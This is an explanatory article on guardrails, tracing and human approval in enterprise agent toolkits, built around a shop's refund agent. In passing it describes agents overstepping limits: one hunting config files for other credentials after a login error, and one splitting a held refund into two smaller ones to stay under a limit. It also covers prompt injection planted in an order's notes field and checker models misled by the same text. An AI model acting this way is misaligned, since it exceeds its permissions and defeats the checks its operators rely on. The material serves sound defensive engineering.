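# Guardrails, tracing and human approval in enterprise agent development kits

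## What an agent toolkit is and where its safeguards act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task is complete. The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any action it specifies, such as a database query or payment, and returns the result to the model. A company can write this code itself or build on an agent SDK (software development kit), a library that supplies the loop, tool handling and a set of safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and LangChain's LangGraph.

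Agent development kits vary in how much they do for the developer. OpenAI sells direct access to its models through the Responses API, which leaves the developer to build the agent, and it also sells an Agents API that runs the entire harness on OpenAI's servers. The Agents SDK falls between the two and runs inside the customer's own application. Under OpenAI's division of the work, the customer's server is responsible for the tools, storage and approval decisions, while the SDK runs the loop and invokes the tools. The SDK therefore mostly provides places to attach safeguards. A refund tool, for example, has no approval step until a developer sets one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automatic reviewer for its actions, but applications built with the SDK do not inherit it, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

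Some parts of agent toolkits existed before the toolkits themselves. LangChain's first library appeared in late 2022 and soon let developers attach callbacks, functions that run at each model or tool call. In April 2023 Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, a library of programmable checks for chatbots. OpenAI published an experimental agent library, Swarm, in 2024 and followed it with the Agents SDK on 11 March 2025. *New tools for building agents* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the SDK's built-in guardrails and tracing, and its sample code includes a tool for submitting refunds. On 15 April 2026, according to *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (OpenAI, 2026), the company added sandboxes and separated the harness from the machines that run model-written code, which helps to keep credentials off those machines. By then Anthropic had begun to host the harness itself through Claude Managed Agents.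 The Italian edition of the launch post, *Agenti Claude gestiti* (Anthropic, 2026), is dated 8 April 2026. OpenAI's hosted equivalent, described in *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026), entered public beta on 10 September.

### One run, step by step

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop in which the harness calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the harness executes them and calls the model again with the results. If the model hands the task to another agent, the harness switches to that agent. If the output is a final answer and no tool work remains, the run ends. Anthropic's documentation describes the same cycle for the Claude Agent SDK.

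A support agent for an online shop might have three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send an e-mail. A customer writes that the headphones in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model this message, together with the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, in this case to look up order 4417. The harness runs the function and adds the result (headphones, €80, delivered Tuesday, the customer's address, a notes field) to the conversation. It then calls the model a second time, and the model requests a refund of €80 on order 4417. After the refund goes through, a third model call produces a request to e-mail the customer. The fourth produces plain text, "Your refund is on its way", which the harness returns as the answer.

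This run makes three tool calls and four passes through the model, which the Claude Agent SDK counts as four turns. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent on a run, but either cap can stop the run before its task is finished. With a limit of two turns, this run would issue the refund but stop before e-mailing the customer.

### Where the safeguards attach

A guardrail automatically checks an input, an output or a tool call, and can allow, change or stop what it checks. It can also halt the whole run by sending the harness a signal called a tripwire. A permission rule, which is cruder, allows, denies or sends for approval every tool call that matches a fixed pattern. An approval step holds a tool call until a person, or a policy acting for one, accepts or rejects it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent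 can reach. Some companies also put a policy gateway between the agent and its tools, which is a separate service that applies written rules to each call. The trace is the record of the run and consists of spans, which are timed records of individual operations.

On the refund run they attach as follows.

| Point in the run | What can act there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Input guardrail | Stop a message that has nothing to do with an order |
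| The model proposes a tool call | Permission rule, tool guardrail, approval step | Allow every look-up; compare the refund with the price paid; hold refunds above €50 for a member of staff |
| The tool runs | Sandbox, policy gateway | Keep payment credentials out of the agent's reach; refuse a second refund on the same order |
| The result goes back to the model | Tool guardrail on the result | Screen the order's notes field for planted instructions |
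| The model gives its final answer | Output guardrail | Remove a card number from the reply |
| Throughout | Trace | Record each call with its arguments, result and time |

An output guardrail examines the final answer only after the refund has been paid, which is why OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The sandbox matters a great deal for an agent that writes and runs code, but it can't stop the support agent from issuing a wrong refund, because the refund tool has legitimate access to the payment system.

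Safeguards also differ in what happens after they are triggered. In OpenAI's kit, a guardrail exception counts as a failed run, whereas an approval request pauses the run so that it can resume later from the same state. In the Claude Agent SDK, the model receives the denial of a call as a tool result and typically tries something else. Developers often want this, but if a rule holds refunds above €50, the model might respond to a denial by requesting two refunds of €40, each under the limit.

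If a developer instead writes the refund limit into the conversation, the model may ignore it or lose it during a long session. When the context window fills, the Claude Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule in the harness does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

The trace doesn't block an agent's actions, but without it a company may not know that an action should have been blocked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such records, points out that even a correct final answer does not reveal whether the tool calls behind it were justified or where a failure began. For example, an agent could tell a customer "Your refund is on its way" after refunding the wrong order.

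### How a run goes wrong

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it works towards the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Similarly, the support agent might give a full refund to a customer who had complained only about the delivery charge.

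It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

An agent may follow instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. If customers can write in an order's notes field, that field is an obvious place to plant such instructions.

The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote around the time of its Sonnet 4.6 model that it had not seen this in practice, based on its own evaluations.

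Many customer service failures are probably ordinary mistakes. The agent may pick the wrong tool and e-mail a promise of a refund without issuing one, or pick the right tool but enter order 4471 instead of 4417. Anthropic's log includes a similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The call was well formed, so a check on format alone would have passed it. To catch the error, a check needs a fact from outside the call, such as who owns the job.

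Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the right defence in all four of its cases. That seems right at the moment of the call, since a guardrail that compares the refund with the price paid will stop an €800 refund on an €80 order whatever led to it. But different causes get past different checks. For example, an injected instruction to refund €80 on the attacker's own €80 order passes the price comparison.

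### Why long runs need checks

Suppose a task takes N steps, all of them necessary, and each comes out right with probability p regardless of how the others went. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all steps right}) = p^{N}.$$

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a run of four steps succeeds 96% of the time and a run of 20 steps about 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

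The evidence suggests that an agent's chance of getting a step right does depend on how the other steps went. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones. From a manual reading of failed runs, it estimates that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text environment). These figures are rough because deciding whether a single step was correct on such tasks takes some judgement.

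This tends to make the formula's estimate of the chance of a flawless run too low. The exact calculation multiplies each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and that probability can be well above the average when errors cluster in bad runs. Suppose nine runs in ten have no errors, and the tenth gets each step right only 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the share of flawless 20-step runs is 91% instead of 82%.

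Measurements also suggest that assuming independent errors underestimates how often agents complete whole tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent requests to software services, the model gpt-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. Independence would predict a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20 segments, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Grading may explain some of that gap, because a chain's score depends only on its last segment and the earlier checks that later work relies on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that independence also underestimated success on ALFWorld for both models it tested. Selective grading is a less likely explanation there because every step has an exact label. The paper adds that direct measurements in deployed agents remain scarce.

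The 82% therefore illustrates how small error rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. If errors cluster, the outcome depends heavily on what happens after the first one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, and in the mathematical model of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, long-run survival depends mainly on the rate at which detection leads to recovery. Both results favour checks during the run over a check at the end. If the support agent looks up the wrong order at the start, it will go on to refund the wrong order and write to the wrong customer, each step consistent with the one before. If the mistake is caught before the refund, the agent only has to repeat the look-up, but after the refund the shop has to ask for its money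 back.

### What would show that a safeguard works

A check's false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Tuning a check to lower one rate usually raises the other. In Anthropic's own test, its automatic approver missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use.

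The practical effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the support agent proposes 10,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, and a check has exactly the rates just given. It stops about 17 of the wrong refunds and misses the other three. It also blocks about 40 good ones, so about seven in ten of the refunds it blocks are good.

These rates measure the accuracy of the check. They don't show whether fewer customers receive wrong refunds, because the agent may find another way to issue a refund after a block, and staff may approve whatever the check holds without reviewing it carefully. Showing that a safeguard reduces failures also requires a comparison group, a defined outcome and a count of all runs.

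The comparison group is the same agent handling similar requests without the safeguard, preferably with requests assigned at random. Otherwise, differences in the difficulty of the requests can be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeed 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made success less likely, or harder tasks may produce both more failed edits and more eventual failures. A shop has the same problem if it sends only large refunds for approval and then compares them with small ones. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* reports a gain in task success of "up to 10 points" over a standard prompting loop in internal tests on generating structured files. But the test compares whole harnesses, so it cannot isolate the effect of any safeguard,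 and "up to" gives the best result rather than the typical one.

Testers need to define the outcome before the test starts, for example as a payment the customer had no right to under the shop's written policy. In OpenAI's announcement of the Agents API, an executive at Ciridae, a customer, says that its evaluation score "went from 0.71 to 0.85". The announcement doesn't describe the content of that evaluation or give the number of runs.

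Counting all runs is hard because people can't report failures they don't notice. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's set came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits any that nobody noticed, and the miss rate on those could be quite different. Measuring rare failures also requires very large samples. If one run in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund, a trial needs about 47,000 runs with a safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguard halves the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

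## Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK, describes three kinds of automatic check. Input guardrails check the message that starts a run, output guardrails check the answer that ends it, and tool guardrails apply to individual tools. The developer writes each check as a function, and the SDK determines when it runs and what happens to its result. For example, even a perfectly accurate check cannot stop a payment if it runs after the payment is made, or if it is attached to an agent where the SDK never calls it.

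### Checks on the first message and the final answer

An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent, which for the shop's support agent is the customer's message. In Python it also receives the agent itself and a context object, where the application can keep facts such as the customer's account number. The guardrail function returns an object containing a true-or-false tripwire value and any extra information the developer wants to keep, such as the reason for the verdict. If the tripwire value is true, the SDK raises an exception and halts the run. The application has to catch this exception and decide what to show the customer, because the agent will not produce an answer.

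An output guardrail receives the agent's final answer and returns the same kind of object, and neither of its two fields holds corrected text. OpenAI lists redaction among the uses of output guardrails, but with this design the application would have to redact the reply itself, for instance by catching the exception and sending a copy without the card number.

A guardrail function can contain any code. For example, a few lines could search a reply for card numbers and would take almost no time to run. OpenAI's examples instead call a second, cheaper model to decide whether a customer is asking a support agent for help with maths homework. This is partly to save money, since it keeps such requests away from an expensive model.

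In *OpenAI Agents SDK*, published the day the SDK launched, the software developer Simon Willison doubted the idea of solving AI security problems with more AI. The agent and the model that checks it read the same text, so a message written to mislead the agent may also mislead the checker. The checker has only one narrow question to answer and no tools, so the most an attacker can do to it directly is change its verdict. But a wrong verdict is enough for the attack to succeed if the agent is also easy to persuade.

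Guardrail code can also have ordinary bugs. One input example in OpenAI's JavaScript documentation has its condition reversed, so it triggers the tripwire when the message is *not* maths homework, although the surrounding code is written for a request to solve an equation to trigger it. A shop that copied the example would block customers' ordinary questions and let homework requests through. The example also lets a message through when the checking model returns no verdict. That may be fine for homework, but for sensitive actions in security work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

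### Checks on a tool call

A tool guardrail wraps one tool and runs every time the agent calls it. A tool input guardrail receives the proposed call and its arguments before the tool runs, while a tool output guardrail runs afterward and also receives the result. Since version 0.6.5, from January 2026, Python developers can set both in the line of code that turns a function into a tool, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.6.5*, a copy of the release notes.

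There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Before the tool runs | After the tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call goes ahead, or the next guardrail runs | The model receives the result |
| Reject with a message | The SDK skips the call and gives the model the message | The SDK replaces the result with the message |
| Throw an error | The run halts before the call | The run halts, but the tool's effects remain |

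Rejecting with a message suits mistakes the model can fix. If the support agent requests an €800 refund on an €80 order, a message that the refund exceeds the price paid lets it correct the amount. The message also lets a model that is pursuing the wrong goal look for a way around the rule, as with the two €40 refunds. An error stops such attempts, at least within that run, but it leaves the customer without an answer and does not reverse what earlier tools have done. It seems sensible to use a message for a wrong amount and an error for something like a refund to an unknown bank account.

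A guardrail on a tool's output is best suited to tools that only read data. The shop could use one to screen an order's notes field for planted instructions before the model sees them. On the refund tool, a guardrail could lead the model to retry a refund that has already gone through. If the payment system's reply contained a card number, the guardrail might replace the whole reply with a message that the output contained sensitive data, and the model would lose its confirmation of the refund. The message would need to state that the refund succeeded.

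OpenAI's sample tool guardrail looks for secrets by searching a call's arguments for "sk-", the prefix of OpenAI's access keys. It would catch a key pasted as plain text, but it would miss a password or an encoded key, and it would reject a call that mentions a "desk-lamp" or a "risk-free trial". The sample is only meant to show the mechanism, but it illustrates how a rule on the text of a call can have high false-positive and miss rates at once.

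The refund tool's guardrail should look up the price paid in the shop's own database. If it relied on a price the model passed as an argument, the model could supply a wrong price along with a wrong refund.

### A tripwire that fires too late

By default, the SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent, starting the check and the first model call at the same time. The alternative is blocking execution, in which the check has to finish before the model starts.

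Suppose a check takes 900 milliseconds because it calls a second model. The customer's message includes everything needed for a refund, so the agent requests one straight away. The check will eventually flag the message as fraudulent.

| Time | Parallel execution | Blocking execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check and the agent's model both start | The check starts |
| 600 ms | The model requests a refund | The check is still running |
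| 700 ms | The refund runs | The check is still running |
| 900 ms | The tripwire fires, 200 ms too late | The tripwire fires and the model never starts |

Suppose a check takes time *g* and the agent takes time *t* to reach its first harmful action. In parallel execution, the tripwire is too late to stop that action whenever *t* < *g*. Blocking execution prevents this by delaying the action until *g* + *t*, but it also makes every run *g* longer, here 900 ms, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. With a parallel check, a harmless run that takes *T* on its own takes only the longer of *g* and *T*, so a run of several seconds is not delayed.

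The race is easy to miss in testing. In the refund run described earlier, the agent looked up the order first and requested the refund on its second pass through the model. At the speeds assumed here, that pass would end well after 900 ms, so the tripwire would trigger in time. The same guardrail could therefore pass a test with a typical conversation but fail when a customer gives all the details at once or when the checking model is slow. A check that runs a few lines of ordinary code would almost always finish in time, so the risk is mostly with checks that call a model or another service.

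A shop can also avoid most of the delay by moving the check from the message to the refund tool. A guardrail on the tool's input always finishes before the tool runs. If one conversation in ten includes a refund, a 900 ms check on that tool adds 90 ms to the average conversation, compared with 900 ms for a blocking check on every message. The tool guardrail protects the action that costs the shop money, but it won't stop the agent from giving information to a fraudulent customer.

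### How the blocking option came about

On 29 March 2025, 18 days after the launch, a GitHub user, rach (2025), proposed a change to version 0.0.7 in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*. The change would prevent the race by making the agent wait for the guardrails to finish. In rach's example, an agent with access to a file system might delete a file even if a guardrail against deletion triggered its tripwire. A maintainer at OpenAI closed the proposal three days later, writing that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted the check first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the reply cited latency.

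Both sides had a point. A developer could get blocking behaviour from the first day with a single "if" statement. But "guardrail" and "tripwire" both suggest something that stops an action before it happens, and a developer who had not read the documentation closely could easily have relied on guardrails to do that.

Two further complaints concerned tools that ran despite a tripwire. One was issue 889 on the project's GitHub page. The other, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, was adeelmc's report on version 0.1.0, which OpenAI released in June 2025. It described a somewhat different fault from the one in the timeline, because the record of the run showed tools starting after the guardrail had already raised its exception. Running the guardrail in parallel with the agent explains why a tool might start before the verdict, but a tool that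 starts afterwards means that the SDK has failed to cancel the agent's remaining work, which is harder to defend as a trade for speed.

In October 2025, pull request 1914 proposed running the checks sequentially. The maintainer declined to remove parallel execution, and a blocking option followed, probably in November. Version 0.5.0 came out on 5 November (OpenAI, 2026), and its release notes, as republished by the release-tracking site NewReleases, do not list the option. It most likely arrived in one of the next two releases, 0.5.1 on 13 November or 0.6.0 on 18 November.

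The Python documentation, also titled *Guardrails*, still gives parallel execution as the default and warns that the agent may already have run tools when the check fails. The JavaScript documentation has the same default and a similar warning. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, which covers breaking changes up to version 0.13.0 of March 2026, lists no change to this default. Developers who want the check to run first have to set `run_in_parallel` to false, or `runInParallel` in JavaScript.

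OpenAI has since fixed part of how the SDK behaves after a tripwire fires. Version 0.8.0, released on 5 February 2026, cancels the model's work when a parallel input guardrail trips, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*. Version 0.14.1, released on 15 April, stops further tools in streamed runs, where the application receives output piece by piece, once the SDK has detected the tripwire (NewReleases, *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*). These changes address the fault that adeelmc reported, but they can't prevent a tool from running before the tripwire fires, such as a refund that runs at 700 ms when the tripwire fires at 900 ms.

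Cancelling a task also does not stop an ordinary synchronous Python tool that has already started. Since version 0.8.0, the SDK runs these tools on separate worker threads, which keep running after the task is cancelled. Even if the thread did stop, the payment company might already have received the request.

The JavaScript kit may have moved towards a compromise. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists a fix that makes non-streamed runs wait for parallel input guardrails before resolving the turn. If "resolving the turn" includes running the tools, the model can generate its response during the check, but no tool runs until the check has passed. On the timeline above, a harmless refund would then wait about 300 ms instead of 900 ms, and a fraudulent one would never run. OpenAI's JavaScript documentation still warns that tools may run before a parallel check finishes,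 so the installed version should be tested before relying on this behaviour.

### A refund made by the middle agent

The SDK lets one agent hand a conversation to another, and companies often use this to divide work between specialists. Suppose the shop has three agents, each with an input guardrail and an output guardrail. A triage agent reads the customer's message and hands the conversation to a refund agent. The refund agent pays the refund and hands the conversation to a closing agent, which writes the reply.

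Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

| Check | Does it run? |
|---|---|
| Triage agent, input guardrail | Yes, on the customer's message |
| Triage agent, output guardrail | No |
| Refund agent, input guardrail | No |
| Refund tool, tool guardrail | Yes, if the tool is a function that the developer supplied |
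| Refund agent, output guardrail | No |
| Closing agent, input guardrail | No |
| Closing agent, output guardrail | Yes, but after the payment |

The check on the tool is the only one between the refund agent's decision and the payment. The triage agent's input guardrail ran before anyone had mentioned an amount, and it was not given the order's notes field, which the refund agent read later. If the notes contain planted instructions, a guardrail on the customer's message cannot detect them, however accurate it is.

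If the customer writes again and the application sends the new message directly to the refund agent, that agent is now first in the chain, so its input guardrail runs instead of the triage agent's. A rule that the shop wants to apply to every message should therefore be on every agent that could receive one directly.

In the Python kit, according to *Guardrails*, tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which are functions that developers define in their own code and register as tools. They do not cover the tools OpenAI hosts, such as web search, file search, its code interpreter and its connections to remote tool servers through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services). They also do not cover the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or edit files, or the call that hands a conversation from one agent to another. A tool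 guardrail therefore can't stop the triage agent from picking the wrong specialist.

This matters for an enterprise because some of the tools that guardrails don't cover are among the most powerful. If the shop reaches its payment provider through a hosted MCP connection instead of its own refund function, the last check before the payment no longer runs. The developer could write a small function that calls the payment provider and attach the guardrail to that. Otherwise the protection has to come from an approval step or a service outside the agent.

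A company may also run the refund agent as a tool of a manager agent, which keeps control of the conversation. In the Python kit, developers cannot currently attach tool guardrails directly to an agent used this way. They can still attach a guardrail to the refund function inside that agent, as OpenAI recommends for manager-style designs.

### OpenAI's separate Guardrails library

The SDK lets developers add their own checks but includes few ready-made ones. OpenAI publishes those in a separate library called Guardrails. They include checks for hateful or violent content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Examples* also includes masking personal data and a hallucination check that compares the model's statements with documents the company supplies.

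A company can use the library by replacing OpenAI's ordinary client, the code that sends requests to the model, with a version that runs the configured checks on every request. A violation raises an exception by default. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains how to suppress the exception and inspect the results instead, which could be useful for trying out a new check on live traffic before letting it block anything. Checking every request also avoids the restriction of guardrails to the first and last agents, provided that the agents in between use the same client. But it takes more time. If a blocking check takes 900 ms and a run calls the model four times, the customer waits 3.6 seconds longer.

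The library also has an agent class for the Agents SDK, with different coverage. This class runs the prompt-injection check before and after each tool call, and the checks for jailbreaks and personal data on the agent's input or output. When the prompt-injection check finds a violation, the class by default rejects the call or its result with a message, so that the agent can continue and explain the problem to the user. A setting makes the violation raise an error that halts the run instead.

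The prompt-injection check tests whether a tool call matches what the user wanted. If a customer asks about a delivery date and the agent requests a refund because of something in the notes field, the check should detect the mismatch. If the customer dishonestly asks for €800 back on an €80 order, the refund matches what the user wanted, so this check has no basis for flagging it. The price comparison catches that case, so the shop needs both checks.

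The library also lets developers choose between speed and safety at the end of a run. OpenAI's examples include a "fast" mode that streams the answer to the user while the checks run, and a "slow" mode that finishes the checks first. In the fast mode, a user may read part of a forbidden answer before a check catches it, which is tolerable if the answer is only off topic but bad if it contains someone else's address.

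OpenAI's tutorial *Building Governed AI Agents* (23 February 2026) combines the library with the SDK in an assistant for a private equity firm. A triage agent passes questions to specialists on deals, portfolio companies and investors, and the firm keeps its guardrail settings in a package that every team can install. Hostile test messages go through the same path as real questions. The tutorial recommends measuring the checks by precision, the share of blocked cases that were bad, and recall, the share of bad cases that a check catches.

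Recall may carry over from a test set to a deployed agent if the bad cases are similar. Precision usually doesn't, because it falls when bad cases are rare, as in the example of the 10,000 refunds. If a share *π* of cases is bad, the check has recall *r*, and it blocks a share *f* of harmless cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A hypothetical check that has 95% recall and blocks 2% of harmless messages would have a precision of about 98% on a test set in which half the messages are bad, but only about 9% in a shop where one message in 500 is bad. A precision figure or a single accuracy score therefore means little unless the make-up of the dataset is also given.

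Adding more checks increases the share of harmless messages that are blocked. If five checks each block 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they block 4.9%. The errors probably overlap somewhat, which would lower the total, but a company that switches on every check in the library should measure the combined rate rather than each check's rate alone.

### Callbacks in Google's kit

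Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) handles the same problem with callbacks, functions that the harness runs before and after each agent, model call and tool call. If a callback that runs before a tool call returns nothing, the harness runs the tool. If it returns a result, the harness skips the tool and gives the model that result instead. A callback that runs before a model call can edit the request or supply a response in place of the model's.

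The harness waits for the callback, so the check normally finishes before the model starts, an order that OpenAI's SDK offers as an option for input guardrails. Waiting also lets the callback change a message as well as block it. A check that runs in parallel with the model can't usefully remove a card number from the input, because the model has already started processing the original.

A slow callback before the model adds its delay at every pass, whereas an OpenAI input guardrail runs once. Callbacks also belong to particular agents, so a developer can forget to protect the refund agent in Google's kit as well. However, a callback on the middle agent does run in Google's kit. Google also provides plugins, which apply the same callbacks to all the agents in an application. For a shop mainly worried about wrong payments, that is probably the safer arrangement, though a guardrail on OpenAI's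 refund function gives much the same protection for that one action.

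## Pausing for human approval in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK

A guardrail can compare a refund with the price paid, but it can't easily judge whether a customer's claim that a parcel arrived smashed is believable. For decisions like that, a company may want an employee to review the tool call before it runs. The employee may be at lunch or home for the night, so the answer may arrive hours later.

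An ordinary run can't wait long for human approval, because the conversation, the pending call and the name of the active agent exist only in the program's memory, and a restart erases them. The harness therefore has to stop before the tool runs and write the run's state to durable storage. The application then has to send the approval request to someone, match the answer to the right call and load the saved run, possibly on a different machine. Agent SDKs handle stopping, saving and reloading, and the company writes most of the rest.

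### Interruptions and resumable state

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the JavaScript version of the company's SDK pauses a run when the model calls a tool that a developer has marked with the setting `needsApproval`. If the model requests a refund with such a tool, the SDK checks for a stored decision, finds none and does not run the tool. At the end of the turn, the run returns a list of `interruptions`, one for each pending approval, and a `state` object. The application converts the state to text and saves it in a database. Once a staff member decides, the application loads the state, marks the interruption as approved or rejected and passes the state back to the SDK. The same run then continues from where it stopped, so an approved refund goes ahead without first calling the model again. A rejection can include a message that gives the model the reason.

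The pause comes at the end of the turn, so calls from that turn that need no approval presumably run first. If the model requests the refund and the confirmation e-mail together, the customer might read "Your refund is on its way" before anyone has reviewed the refund. The shop could avoid this by having the refund tool send the e-mail after the payment.

With the `alwaysApprove` option, a reviewer's approval also covers every later call to the same tool in the run, and the SDK saves that decision with the state. A reviewer who chooses this option for a €60 refund also approves an €800 refund later in the run.

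The saved state includes the application's context object, so any password a developer puts there ends up in the approvals database. OpenAI leaves its tracing keys out by default. Software updates can also cause problems, because a run that paused under one version of the agent may resume under the next. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each state and keeping the old SDK installed beside the new one until the old runs have finished.

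### Interrupts and checkpoints

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of nodes, which are functions that read and update a shared state. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a node pauses the run by calling `interrupt()` with the information the reviewer needs, and a checkpointer saves the graph's state under a thread ID. To resume, the application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the reviewer's answer, which becomes the return value of `interrupt()`. A new thread ID would start an empty conversation. LangChain's simplest examples keep checkpoints in memory, which is fine for a demonstration, but an overnight wait requires a checkpointer backed by a database.

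`interrupt()` pauses the node by raising an exception, the mechanism programs normally use to report errors. If a developer has wrapped the call in code that catches every exception, the exception never reaches LangGraph and the run doesn't pause. Code later in the node would then run without waiting for an answer, and if that code pays refunds, it would pay them without approval or any warning.

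Developers can use a ready-made component instead of writing their own pauses. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* lists four choices for the reviewer, and the developer decides which of them to allow for each tool.

| Reviewer's choice | What happens to the refund | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | It runs as requested | The tool's result |
| Edit | It runs with the reviewer's arguments | The result, by default after a note about the change |
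| Reject | It does not run | An error with the reviewer's reason |
| Respond | It does not run | The reviewer's message, as a successful result |

"Respond" is meant for tools that ask a person a question. If a reviewer uses it to turn down a refund, the model receives a message marked as success, and the agent may go on to tell the customer that the money is coming. If a reviewer edits a refund from €80 to €50, the model may request another refund to make up the difference, so LangChain advises keeping edits small. The default note instructs the model not to repeat its original call.

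By default, the component works in batched mode. It pauses before any tool from that turn runs, and the application returns a list of decisions in the same order as the calls. A screen that sorts the refunds differently could therefore attach a decision to the wrong refund. LangChain recommends the newer per-call mode for new agents, which identifies each request by an ID. But calls that need no approval run immediately in this mode, so the e-mail could be sent too early here as well.

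### Code that runs twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, the node that paused starts again from its first line. Suppose a node looks up an order, adds "refund requested" to the order's history, e-mails the customer to say that staff are reviewing the case, and then pauses. After the approval, the node repeats all three steps. The second look-up does no harm, but the history gets a duplicate entry and the customer gets a second e-mail.

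An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, but adding a line to its history is not. LangChain advises developers to use only idempotent operations before a pause and to put others after it or in a separate node. If a node calls a second graph that pauses, both the outer node and the paused inner node start again, so developers have to check both for operations that aren't idempotent.

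The repeated code can include a call to the model. If a node calls the model to get a refund amount and then pauses, the model may return a different amount the second time, and the reviewer's approval would apply to an amount they never saw. LangChain's e-mail example avoids this by calling the model in one node and pausing in another.

A list that changes during the pause can cause similar damage, because LangGraph matches answers to pauses by the order of the pauses within the node. Suppose a node pauses for approval of each refund in a list, first A and then B. A reviewer approves A, but by then another process has removed A from the list. When the node restarts, its first pause is for B, which receives the approval meant for A.

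Code after the pause can also repeat. If a program pays the refund and crashes before recording that the node has finished, a retry may pay it again. OpenAI's SDK continues from the interrupted call, but an application can still load the same saved state twice, for example after a double click. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, the web developer Dan Holloran (2026) recommends tying each side effect to the ID of the tool call and refusing to carry it out a second time. This check works best in the payment system, which records whether the refund was paid.

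### The same request in Google's and Microsoft's kits

Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels the confirmation feature experimental. A tool can ask for a yes or no, or for a structured answer such as the number of days of leave a manager grants, and the reply must include the request's ID. The feature doesn't work with ADK's database session store or the one on Google's Vertex AI platform, which makes it harder to build an agent that can wait overnight for approval. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the run ends with an approval request instead of an answer, and the application sends the decision in a new run, whereas OpenAI's SDK resumes the old one. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* sets the approval requirement for a whole function. Google's kit also accepts a rule, such as requiring approval for reimbursements above 1,000 dollars.

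### A $900 refund that waits overnight

Suppose a customer in the United States has bought three monitors at $300 each and writes on Monday afternoon that none has arrived.

| Time | Event | Refund still due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | The agent requests a $900 refund and the run pauses | $900 |
| Monday 19:30 | The courier admits to losing one monitor, and a colleague refunds it by phone | $600 |
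| Tuesday 08:00 | The courier delivers the other two | $0 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A reviewer approves the request as it stood on Monday | $0 |
| Tuesday 09:01 | The run resumes and pays $900 | $0 |

The customer now has $1,200 and two monitors. The saved conversation still contains Monday's look-up, so nothing in it would alert the model. A guardrail that compares the refund with the price paid would also pass the call, since both are $900. The reviewer read the request correctly, but the request was out of date.

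A check inside the refund tool would have prevented the payment by looking up the amount still due in the order database just before paying. LangChain likewise advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before making any change. The check and the payment have to happen as one operation, for instance with the order locked, or a colleague could issue another refund between the two.

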